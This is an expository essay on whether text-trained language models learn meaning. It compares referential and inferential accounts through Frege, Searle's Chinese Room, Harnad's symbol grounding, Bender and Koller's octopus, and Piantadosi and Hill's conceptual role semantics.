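# Can language models learn meaning from text? Referential and inferential accounts

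## What it would be for a language model to learn meaning

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people have written. At this stage the network gets only text, without pictures or anyone pointing at a cat and saying "cat". Models that start this way still come to paraphrase, translate and answer questions fluently, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether this shows that they have learned meaning. Some hold that a word has meaning through its link to things in the world, and doubt that a network can get such a link from words alone. Others hold that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words and thoughts, which a large body of text displays in great detail. This disagreement is much older than language models.

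### Training on the next word

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) illustrates the training with the words "The cat is on the", which a model might continue with "mat". Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a model operates on. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several: OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Successive layers of the network then adjust each list based on the tokens around it. The model uses the result to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(next token | The cat is on the).

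The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output, start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. Suppose that some way into training the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.02 (the figures here are invented), and the text does continue with "mat". The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, here −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. An algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the penalty, then shifts all the weights a little accordingly, including the numbers in the embeddings. If the shift raises the probability of "mat" to 0.03, the penalty falls to about 3.5. Training then continues with the next stretch of text, and so on for billions of steps. To write, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and does the same with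 the longer text.

No one gives a language model a definition of "cat" during training, or tells it that the word is a noun. But the fact that a system is trained to predict tokens does not show that it cannot grasp meaning. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings, and it still produces harmony. The training objective determines which predictions are penalized less, but not how the network comes to make them. Fluent output does not show that a model grasps meaning, either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a perfect conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list, and few people would call it intelligent. Language models do store some of their training text word for word, but they also produce sentences that appear nowhere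 in it, so lookup cannot fully explain their output.

The reason to expect prediction to capture something about meaning is older than neural language models. In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, and in 1957 J. R. Firth summed up the idea: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "coffee" and "tea". Both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so a machine that tracks neighbouring words will treat them as related without being told what either is.

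The simplest such machine counts how often each word appears within, say, two places to the left or right of every other word. In the textbook's illustration, "cherry" occurs 442 times near "pie" and twice near "computer", and "strawberry" has a similar profile. Each profile is a list of numbers, and the standard measure of likeness between two profiles a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Later methods get shorter lists by training a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. In the best known of these, word2vec (2013), some relations between words correspond to directions in the space, so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Word2vec gives "bank" a single point for both its river and money senses, while current language models compute a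 new embedding for each occurrence, so the two uses can end up in different places.

Harris's proposal requires only that the contexts in which a word appears are evidence of its meaning. The structuralist linguistics behind it went further and held that the pattern of these contexts gives the word its meaning. Someone who thinks meaning is a link to the world can accept the first claim and reject the second, and so can acknowledge word2vec's success without giving up that view.

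### Base models and the systems people use

Next-word training alone produces a base model. Millière and Buckner, in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), describe it as a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine. It continues a text plausibly but cannot be relied on to follow an instruction. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations, ask people to rank competing answers, train a second network to predict the rankings, and use that network's scores to adjust the model again. Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), observes that the public ignored GPT-3, a base model, but was astonished by ChatGPT, its fine-tuned descendant. He also notes that base models seem unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, although the probabilities they assign do separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical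 ones. A base model's answers may therefore not show what it has learned.

Many of today's systems also take in images and sound, and many can run programs or search the web. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when an agent deletes a file and then fails to open it, the agent has received feedback from outside the text on its use of the word "delete". They add that this feedback mostly arrives as more text and changes the model's weights only if developers later train on a record of the interaction.

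The base model is therefore the hard case, because text is the only possible source of any meaning it has learned. If a system with a camera and training on human ratings means something by "cat", the camera or the ratings may be the reason, so someone who thinks text alone is not enough can still agree that the system means it.

### Sense, reference and two accounts of meaning

Much of the vocabulary for the dispute goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. People once called a bright body seen before dawn the morning star and one seen after sunset the evening star. Both are the planet Venus. "The morning star is the morning star" is uninformative, but "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery. If a name contributed only the thing it stands for, the two sentences would carry the same information. In *On Sense and Reference*, Frege concluded that a name has a sense as well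 as a reference. The reference is the thing itself, and the sense contains its "mode of presentation", the way the name picks the thing out. He also gave a geometrical example, in which three lines a, b and c cross at one point. "The intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" have the same reference but different senses, and it takes some knowledge to see that they are the same point.

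On a *referential account*, meaning requires a link to the world, and a word means what it does partly because it is about some thing or kind of thing. Such an account can include senses, provided that they lead to a referent. On an *inferential account*, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, thoughts or moves in reasoning. To grasp "cat" is to be ready to conclude that a cat is an animal, that it is not a dog, and that it probably has whiskers. Some philosophers locate these relations in the individual thinker, and others in the rules by which a community asks for and gives reasons. Frege's senses are sometimes described as part of the inferential account, but they don't belong there, because a sense is a way of presenting a referent.

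These are accounts of what meaning is. In *On the Structure of Lexical Competence* (1995), the philosopher Diego Marconi drew a related distinction about what a competent speaker can do. He argued that our ability to use words rests on two kinds of knowledge. *Inferential competence* relates words to other words, as when somebody gives a definition, finds a synonym or draws a conclusion from a statement. *Referential competence* relates words to the world through perception, as when somebody recognises a chair, calls a furry animal "cat" or fetches a hammer on request. Someone who has read a lot about badgers may fail to recognise one, while a toddler who can point out a cat may be able to say almost nothing about it. Marconi also found support for the distinction in neuropsychology.

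The two competences are distinct from the two accounts of meaning. Someone can agree that a language model has inferential competence, since it defines and paraphrases well, and still deny that its words mean anything, because on a referential account that skill is not enough for meaning. If referential competence requires perception, as it does for Marconi, a text-only model lacks it by definition. That leaves the question of whether a word needs the speaker's own perception in order to refer. Millière and Buckner report that the prevailing view among philosophers of language is that it does not, because people refer to many things they have never encountered by relying on other speakers who have.

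### Three questions that run together

"Do language models have meaning?" can be a question about the words a model produces. A parking sign has conventional meaning even though the sign itself understands nothing. A model's sentences have meaning in the same way, because they are in English and readers know English. The dispute is about whether they would have any meaning independently of such readers and, if so, where it would come from.

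Whether a language model learns meaning can also be a question about what goes on inside the model. Many philosophers would say that some state of a frog's nervous system is about flies, even though the frog has no words. When a model processes the word "Paris", a pattern of numbers forms in the network. That pattern might be about the city in France, or it might track only how the string "Paris" occurs in text.

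Understanding is the hardest of these to define. Some writers think it requires consciousness, and others think it requires a set of abilities. Millière and Buckner use the term "semantic competence" instead, because researchers don't agree on how to define understanding or which abilities it should cover. The parking sign has outward meaning but no inner meaning, and the frog has the reverse, which shows how much the answers can differ. Even if a model's word "Paris" refers to Paris, it is therefore still an open question whether the model understands the word.

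The best-known opinion poll on the subject, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), surveyed researchers in language technology in May and June 2022 on whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The share rose to 67% for a model that also had access to images or other such data, so a fair number of respondents saw the missing link to the world as the obstacle. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) made the result widely known but attributed the 51% to all 480 people who completed the survey. The figure comes from the 327 of them who had recently published at least twice in the field's main venues.

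The even split is less informative than it looks. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should, so two respondents could agree on every fact about a model and still answer differently. Answers also varied by region, with 61% of respondents in the United States agreeing, against 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the membership of the field's professional association, which suggests the survey somewhat overstated support for the idea.

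Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from several disciplines and found that 29% regarded current systems as intelligent. This doesn't show a fall from the 51% in 2022, because the 2022 item was about whether understanding is possible in principle. Among linguists who work with the models, confidence has if anything grown. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), written in a debate with sceptical colleagues, calls it "hard to maintain" that the leading models do not understand language at all, while allowing that they may understand it differently from people. That claim is about the models people now hold long conversations with, which have been through post-training.

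### A map of the positions

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) classifies the published views by which kinds of semantics they attribute to a language model. Inferential semantics is a command of the relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics is a connection between words and what they are about. Søgaard further divides the views that accept referential semantics by what secures the connection: something inside the model, something outside it, or outside contact that only chatbots get. These distinctions give four yes-or-no features and sixteen combinations, but only twelve are possible because "reference for any language model" and "reference for chatbots only" exclude each other. He finds five in the literature and proposes a sixth.

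| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference through internal structure | Reference through outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No semantics | no | no | no |
| Inferential only | yes | no | no |
| Reference through internal structure | yes | yes | no |
| Reference through chains of speakers | yes | no | yes |
| Reference only after human feedback | yes | no | chatbots only |
| Søgaard's combination | yes | yes | yes |

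Søgaard places the philosopher John Searle and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller under "no semantics". Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that learns to imitate two islanders' messages without ever seeing what the messages are about. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill represent the inferential-only view. Ellie Pavlick, and Søgaard in earlier work, look for reference in the arrangement of a model's embeddings, which may match the arrangement of the things the words stand for. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen look instead to the human speakers whose words the model takes over. Patrick Butlin, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo with Raphaël Millière, tie reference to what happens when people converse with a model or rate its answers, which is why a base model does not qualify for reference in that row.

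The positions in these rows are closer than they look in the table. Søgaard suspects that the "no semantics" camp, if pressed, would grant that models learn inferential semantics but would not call it semantics. His own claim about internal structure is also more modest than a bare "yes". He distinguishes *strong* referential semantics, a connection to the world itself, from a *weak* kind, a connection to another representation of the world, such as a set of images or recordings of brain activity. He claims experimental support only for the weak kind.

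The writers in the table also do not all address the same question. Søgaard asks about semantic understanding. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whom he lists with the chains-of-speakers view, argue that a model's sentences derive their meaning from the human text it was trained on, and he concedes that they are arguably agnostic about whether the model understands any of it. They answer "yes" about the sentences a model produces, whereas those who answer "yes" because of internal structure are making a claim about states inside the network.

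## The case that text alone cannot give meaning

The view that language models have no semantics at all comes from an argument that Searle published in 1980. At the time, an ambitious language program could answer questions about a visit to a restaurant, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some researchers were already claiming that computers understood at least some natural language. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's point into a puzzle about learning from a dictionary, and in 2020 Bender and Koller used a version of it against neural language models. All of them think a system needs more than symbols, but they differ over what else it needs. Searle, unlike the others, thinks adding a camera would make no difference.

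### The Chinese Room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could answer such questions much as a person would, and its admirers held that it literally understood the story.

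Searle imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the characters that come in, identifying each character only by its shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and whatever he hands back the answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does, Searle concludes that a computer understands nothing either, whatever program it runs, and that its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

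A common reply is that the man is just one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still has no idea that the story is about hamburgers. This answer is disputable, because Searle's evidence that nobody understands is what the man would tell us in English. The same question in Chinese would get the reply that the story is clear, and we can dismiss that reply only if we already believe that running the program is not enough for understanding.

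Searle had hand-written rules in mind, but his argument carries over to neural networks. A language model's computation consists of additions and multiplications that a person could do on paper, given enough time. Searle also considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which the man runs by opening and closing valves on water pipes. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

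Searle applies the same argument to robots. If the computer is put in a machine with a camera and legs, the camera's signals still reach the man in the room as characters he can't read. So the Chinese Room, if it works, applies equally to a computer that learns from video, and isn't specifically about text. Searle accepts that a machine could think, because he regards people as machines, but he says little about which causal powers it would need, except that brains have them.

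### The dictionary-go-round

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, agrees with Searle about symbols but thinks the senses can supply what is missing. Suppose you have to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. You look up one string of characters, find another, look that up, and never arrive at what anything means. Code-breakers have managed something like this with ancient scripts, but they already had a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. Now suppose you have to learn Chinese this way as your *first* language. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that any system with nothing but symbols is in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols.

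Harnad's remedy is sensory grounding, which links some words to things through the senses. Someone who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These copies are enough to tell one horse from another, but to recognise something as a horse, the viewer must also pick out the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and other things that look similar. He suggested that a neural network could learn to pick out these features from examples and corrections. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description.

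Harnad posed the problem in 1990 for systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he denied that neural networks were such systems. Language models are neural networks, so the original argument doesn't automatically apply to them. His point about what the learner has to work with does still apply, and Harnad (2025) makes it at length in *Language writ large*, a dialogue with GPT-4.

Harnad reports that about 1,000 words would need a sensory link before definitions could supply the rest. He and his co-workers drew a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, and looked for the smallest set of words from which one could reach all the others by definition alone. Many different sets of that size will do, and all of them lie within a core that makes up about a tenth of the dictionary. Harnad warns against treating such a set as a syllabus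 for children, who he thinks learn far more than this minimum through the senses.

Harnad argues that a text-only model lacks sensory grounding for every word it has, not just for a thousand of them. He imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The castaway can learn which are safe by trial and error or from a description by someone who already knows. The description helps only if the castaway knows what its words refer to. The teacher doesn't need to know this, because a textbook would do just as well. Like the textbook, a language model can connect a new word to the world for a reader who knows what the other words refer to, but its own words remain unconnected to the world.

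Harnad is surprised that GPT-4 does so well and offers what he calls hunches about why. Words don't resemble the things they stand for, but the overall pattern of what people say and never say may resemble the world, in a way that shows up only at the scale of a model's training text. When a neural network learns a difficult category, its representations of members become more like each other and less like those of non-members, as happens in human perception. Harnad wonders whether something similar helps a model with verbal categories. He also draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's conjecture that sentences which break the deepest rules of grammar are unthinkable. If so, human text contains almost none of them, and a model that imitates the text picks up some of the limits of human thought. Harnad believes these effects restrict what a model will say but don't connect its words to anything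 beyond other words.

Harnad proposes no test of these hunches. He also concedes a lot with the one about shape. If the pattern in a large body of text resembles the world, then a model that has learned the pattern shares something with the world, and Søgaard and others see such resemblances as the beginnings of reference. Harnad rules this out because he holds that grounding must start from the senses, which is the point in dispute.

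### Bender and Koller's argument from form

The modern dispute began with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018, according to Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). It led to Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression e and a communicative intention i that people can use e to convey. When somebody says "Open the window!", the intention concerns an actual window. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Speakers can do this because their language also has a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with a conventional meaning s that stays constant across all its uses. The hearer works out the conventional meaning and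 then guesses the intention from the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the hearer has to realise that this means putting a hand inside their coat.

Bender's University of Washington lecture slides, *Linguistic semantics and NLP* (2020), give a short version of the argument. A machine-learning system cannot learn what is not in its training data. Text consists of form, and it seems to contain meaning only because its readers already know the language. Therefore a system that learns only to predict text cannot learn meaning. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether text lacks the information needed to learn meaning.

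Bender and Koller go further than Searle. Whoever wrote the rules in the Chinese Room presumably knew Chinese, but with a language model, even the process that produces the rules has no access to meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate the gap with Java, a programming language. A Java program turns inputs into outputs when it runs, and they treat that function as the program's meaning. In their example, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees a program's inputs or outputs, and then has to say what a certain program will print. They call the test ridiculous because nothing in the training would have prepared the model for it, and they think the same holds for English. In a companion example, a model gets large amounts of English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

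Real code complicates the Java example because programmers write unit tests, short passages stating that a given input should produce a given output. Bender and Koller accept that a learner might be able to learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but say its developers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, because a model that has to predict the expected output in a test incurs a smaller penalty if it has worked out what the program does, even if nobody has told it what a test is. The formal results on learning from form address how much a learner can work out from clues like this.

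Another argument comes from how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes can learn to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learn a new word from someone who is attending to the same object as they are, but not from someone behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what text contains. Television shows children plenty of the world along with the words, so they can't be failing to learn from it because they receive only linguistic form.

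### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

The paper became famous for a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages along an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A says. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place.

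The octopus does well enough while A just wants company, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with praise, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes the sender meant something by the message. Finally, when a bear attacks, A begs for a way to turn some sticks into a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

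A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" for such a system. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how likely they are to co-occur, without reference to what they mean. People now use the phrase both for the claim that models lack meaning and for the claim that they merely repeat what they have read, though someone could hold either without the other.

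The octopus story likewise combines two claims. The first is that, in principle, nobody can learn meaning from form alone. The second is a prediction that a system with access only to form will eventually fail to respond convincingly. Bender and Koller predict this because people constantly come up with new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

They tested the prediction on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. A prompt about a bear and some sticks produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt produced several suggestions, one of which was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure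 LM".

This forecast has failed, since current models do such sums without trouble. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites experiments in which even small networks of the same general type learned to add integers. He attributes the mistake to overlooking learners that build a model of whatever their data describe. The argument from infinite memory also fails, because a system that has learned to add doesn't need to store every sum. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, reports that in early 2022 the psychologist Taylor Webb tried GPT-3 on abstract problems like those in IQ tests and was shocked by how many it got right.

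No one seems to have published a rerun of the bear and catapult tests on current models, but anyone can put the questions to a chatbot and get a sensible answer. This is an imperfect test because chatbots have been through post-training and many have learned from images, and Bender and Koller always allowed that such data might teach a system some meaning. They also don't say what a good answer about the bear would be, and the standard safety advice depends on the species. Language models have also been trained on survival manuals, whereas the octopus has overheard only two people's chat. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant. That may be true of whether text alone can give meaning, but it was plainly not true of their forecast about which questions a system could answer.

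The claim of principle can survive all this, because Bender and Koller's definition of meaning doesn't mention performance. An octopus that sent A a workable plan might still have no idea what a bear is. Searle's argument assumes perfect answers from the start. Bender and Koller left themselves a similar fallback when they discussed programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched translations. If such programs became as accurate as those that learn from matched translations, they wrote, this would seem either to contradict their conclusion or to show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

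Bender and Koller introduced the octopus to show that a lack of meaning would show up in what a system could do, and they predicted failure on any "sufficiently sensitive test". If every pass is taken to show only that the test was not sensitive enough, no result could count against them, and their case rests on their definition of meaning and the premise that text lacks the information needed to learn it. The failed prediction does weaken a broad version of that premise, because a system could hardly learn from text how to lash sticks together if text held no information about sticks. But text could still hold a great deal of information about how bears, sticks and ropes behave without settling which things in the world the words refer to.

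### Traces of the world, and what counts as meaning

Guerzhoy takes up that possibility in his reply to the octopus argument. He says astronomers were once in a similar position, watching lights move across the sky without knowing the mechanism. They tried many wrong theories, and the best Earth-centred models at first predicted the data better than Copernicus's did. They eventually found the right theory, partly by preferring simpler ones. He suggests the octopus could likewise settle on the simplest account of life above the sea that explains the messages. Guerzhoy has his students consider whether it might identify words for the tides by feeling the tides itself, which he admits is a sort of cheating. He then has them consider whether it could start, without cheating, from constants such as π, which play the same role wherever people discuss geometry.

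The comparison supports the idea that a learner can work out a theory of what produced a stream of data, but it helps less with reference. The astronomers could see the planets, so they never had to work out which objects their records were about, whereas the octopus has only the records. Harnad's remark about code-breakers applies here too, since code-breakers already know a world in which to look for the answer. Guerzhoy concludes only that he knows of no clear reason why the octopus could not succeed.

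Søgaard is more confident. He had criticised the philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe for denying that language models could understand, and argued that the models already have inferential semantics and could acquire referential semantics. His example was a radio with a one-pixel camera that learns from talk shows how people use colour words. It then matches the pattern among the words to the pattern among the colours its camera registers, although nobody pairs a word with a colour. If such patterns match closely enough for this to work, the model with unlabelled photographs could learn more than Bender and Koller supposed.

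Landgrebe and Smith (2024), in *Why machines do not understand*, reply that in a machine, inferential semantics "is just syntax". They argue that words are related as they are because people use them to talk about reality. Writing a sentence down separates it from the speaker's intentions and leaves only a trace of them in the arrangement of symbols. A language model captures that arrangement, but only a human reader can put the meaning back. They compare calling the arrangement semantics to defining flying as moving in the air and then jumping up and down to prove that one can fly.

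Some of this disagreement is about terminology. Landgrebe and Smith grant that a model can encode synonymy and family relationships, which is much of what Søgaard means by inferential semantics. Their answer to the radio is weaker. They object that Søgaard has given it a will, which they say no machine could have because nobody can model a will mathematically. But the radio's desire to learn colour words is only a storytelling device, since the matching procedure would work equally well or badly without it.

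Their substantive claim is that relations among words have meaning only because people first use words to refer to things. Bender and Koller build a similar assumption into their working definition, which makes meaning a relation to something outside language. They defend it on the ground that any other definition would ignore what language is for, which is conveying communicative intentions. Yet their examples often test the ability to identify what a word refers to, and a person can lack that ability and still grasp what a speaker intends. The octopus in the catapult case can't pick out a coconut, but a reader who can't recognise a badger still understands well enough when a neighbour says that one has got into the shed. Whether a *speaker* needs intentions in order to mean anything is a separate question. Piantadosi and Hill reject outright the assumption that meaning starts with reference,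 and hold that most meaning comes from the relations among a thinker's concepts.

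## The case that meaning is conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning assumes what is in dispute. They draw instead on conceptual role semantics, which philosophers developed decades earlier. On this theory, a concept gets its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the part it plays in a thinker's perception, reasoning and decisions. A word gets its meaning from the concept it expresses.

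### How a role could be a meaning

The standard example comes from physics. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) recalls that his first physics course introduced "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once, without defining them in words he already knew. He learned how the terms relate to each other, how some of them relate to familiar words, and how to get the right numerical answers to problems.

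Newton's equation f = m·a shows how the terms "force" and "mass" can fix each other's meaning. A teacher might explain force as what makes a mass accelerate, and mass as what determines how much force a given acceleration takes. These definitions are circular, but a student can still use the terms to work out, for example, that a force of 6 newtons gives a 2-kilogram mass an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. According to Block, learning what the terms mean consists of becoming able to use them in this way. Harnad could point out that the student has already spent years pushing and lifting things, and Block's account does include some links to words the student already knows.

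The theory also has to explain how a symbol in the head could have a role without someone in there reading it. Block's example is the arrow in the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". Suppose a thinker has stored this sentence. Coming to believe that Felix is a cat then tends to produce the belief that he is an animal, and learning that he is not an animal tends to produce the belief that he is not a cat. Wondering whether he is an animal tends to lead to checking whether he is a cat. If the arrow regularly works like this, it means "if … then", whereas the word "glurg" has no such role and so means nothing. Each step is an ordinary process of cause and effect, so no one has to read the symbol.

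A thought's conceptual role includes only some of its effects. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects related to people's meals. If a herring amuses a penguin, that effect isn't part of its culinary role. Similarly, a happy thought might improve someone's health without affecting what the thought means.

*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) uses the theory to support the reply that Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese as a whole system, even though the man inside does not. If meaning depends on how symbols interact across a system, whether the man understands Chinese is no more relevant than whether a single computer chip does. But the conceptual roles Block describes extend from the senses to action, and a text-only model has at most the part in between. Applying the theory to such a model therefore requires the further claim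 that this middle part is enough for some meaning.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill begin their defence of that claim with words that have no obvious referent. It is hard to say what object "justice" or "wit" stands for. "Perpetual motion machine" cannot stand for anything, since no such machine is possible, yet people understand it well enough to explain why. People can also immediately understand a made-up phrase like "aphid-sized accordion".

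Piantadosi and Hill's main example is a postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has thought of all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents cannot determine the concept. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get it delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone could see at once that you might buy stamps with them, because a change in what counts as payment carries over to connected concepts.

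These examples show that someone can understand a word without being acquainted with its referents, and that some meaningful words have none. They are less of a problem for a referential account that lets words combine. Aphids and accordions exist, so Harnad could treat "aphid-sized accordion" as he treats "zebra", as a description made from words already linked to the world, but "justice" is harder for him to explain. Reference also still has a role in the stamp example, because Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations allows a person to work out which things are stamps.

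Piantadosi and Hill's view is milder than their title suggests. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others, much as colour does. On this view, Bender and Koller's octopus has parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, including what coconuts look like. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew that water is H₂O. The discovery enriched the concept by connecting "water" to "hydrogen" and "oxygen", but the word already had meaning. Likewise, on their view, giving a model a camera would add to what its words mean, but the words would have meant something before then.

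If meaning lies in relations among internal states, we have to examine those relations in a language model, because we cannot determine meaning from the model's training text or from the fact that it was trained to predict words. Blockhead's stored list may hold all the right answers about stamps, but Blockhead has no internal state for stamps that interacts with one for letters. A conceptual role theorist can therefore deny that Blockhead means anything while leaving open whether a language model does.

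Piantadosi and Hill think the evidence so far gives "a promising, partial affirmative" answer for language models. Some of that evidence is success at tasks such as answering factual questions and extending stories. By their own standard this evidence is indirect, since Blockhead could succeed too. Studies of the representations themselves are more direct evidence. In one study they cite, researchers aligned the word embeddings of two languages and translated between them without being told which words matched. This would hardly work unless the two sets of embeddings had similar internal relations.

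*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the theory applies at all, because the processing inside a language model doesn't resemble the kind the theory describes. Block did assume that thoughts have reusable parts, as sentences have words, and he accepted that his version would be false if they didn't. He said he would then look for a version without this assumption. Piantadosi and Hill suggest how a neural network could provide something like these parts, as discussed below in connection with logic.

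### Why text might reveal roles

A model could have the right internal relations only if its training gave it some way to find them. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text provides clues to people's conceptual roles because those roles produced the text. They compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon, which is possible because gravity governs how the moon moves. Guerzhoy's astronomers were also looking for a hidden cause, but he wanted the octopus to discover the islanders' surroundings, while Piantadosi and Hill need a model to recover only how people's concepts fit together.

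If meaning is conceptual role, it is easier to learn from text in one respect. People who accept that Felix is a cat usually write as though he is an animal, so the relation between the two thoughts appears in text as a relation between sentences. The text does not need to pair the word "cat" with actual cats.

Text leaves out most of what goes on in people's heads, but Piantadosi and Hill argue that this need not prevent a model from learning meaning. They cite "Geometry from a Time Series", a 1980 paper by Norman Packard and colleagues, which showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a physical system with several changing quantities from a record of only one of them.

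In the simple case of a pendulum, the state at any moment consists of a position and a velocity. In suitable units these are cos t and −sin t, so a graph of one against the other is a circle. If an instrument records only the position, we can pair each reading with the one from a quarter of a period earlier. The pairs are then cos t and cos(t − π/2), which equals sin t, so plotting them also gives a circle. The velocity can therefore be recovered from the order of the position readings, even though the instrument never measured it.

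Language is far messier than a pendulum, because the millions of people who contribute to a model's training text make mistakes, tell lies and disagree. Piantadosi and Hill offer the result as an analogy, and conclude from it at least that we can't easily tell by intuition what a learner could deduce from text. That seems right, and it counts against the view that text obviously contains too little. However, the current in a simple electrical circuit can rise and fall in exactly the same way as the pendulum, and the reconstruction would then give the same circle. It recovers how the quantities are related, but not whether they belong to a pendulum or a circuit.

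### How a network could imitate logic

Logical words should be the easiest case for the theory. Piantadosi (2020) observes in *The Computational Origin of Representation* that there is nothing inherently "or"-like about a person's mental symbol for OR. It differs from the symbol for AND in how it interacts with other symbols, especially TRUE and FALSE. He says the same of the symbols in a computer. The pattern 11010 in an alien's computer might stand for 26, −5 or −6, depending on how the machine handles negative numbers. To find out which, we would have to see what addition and negation did to it.

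Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic, shows how parts with no logical meaning of their own can take on logical roles. Let TRUE be a procedure that takes two items and returns the first, and let FALSE be one that returns the second. AND takes two inputs, p and q, and applies p to the items q and FALSE. If p is TRUE, it returns the first item, q; if p is FALSE, it returns the second, FALSE. This is how "and" should behave, even though the procedures only pick items.

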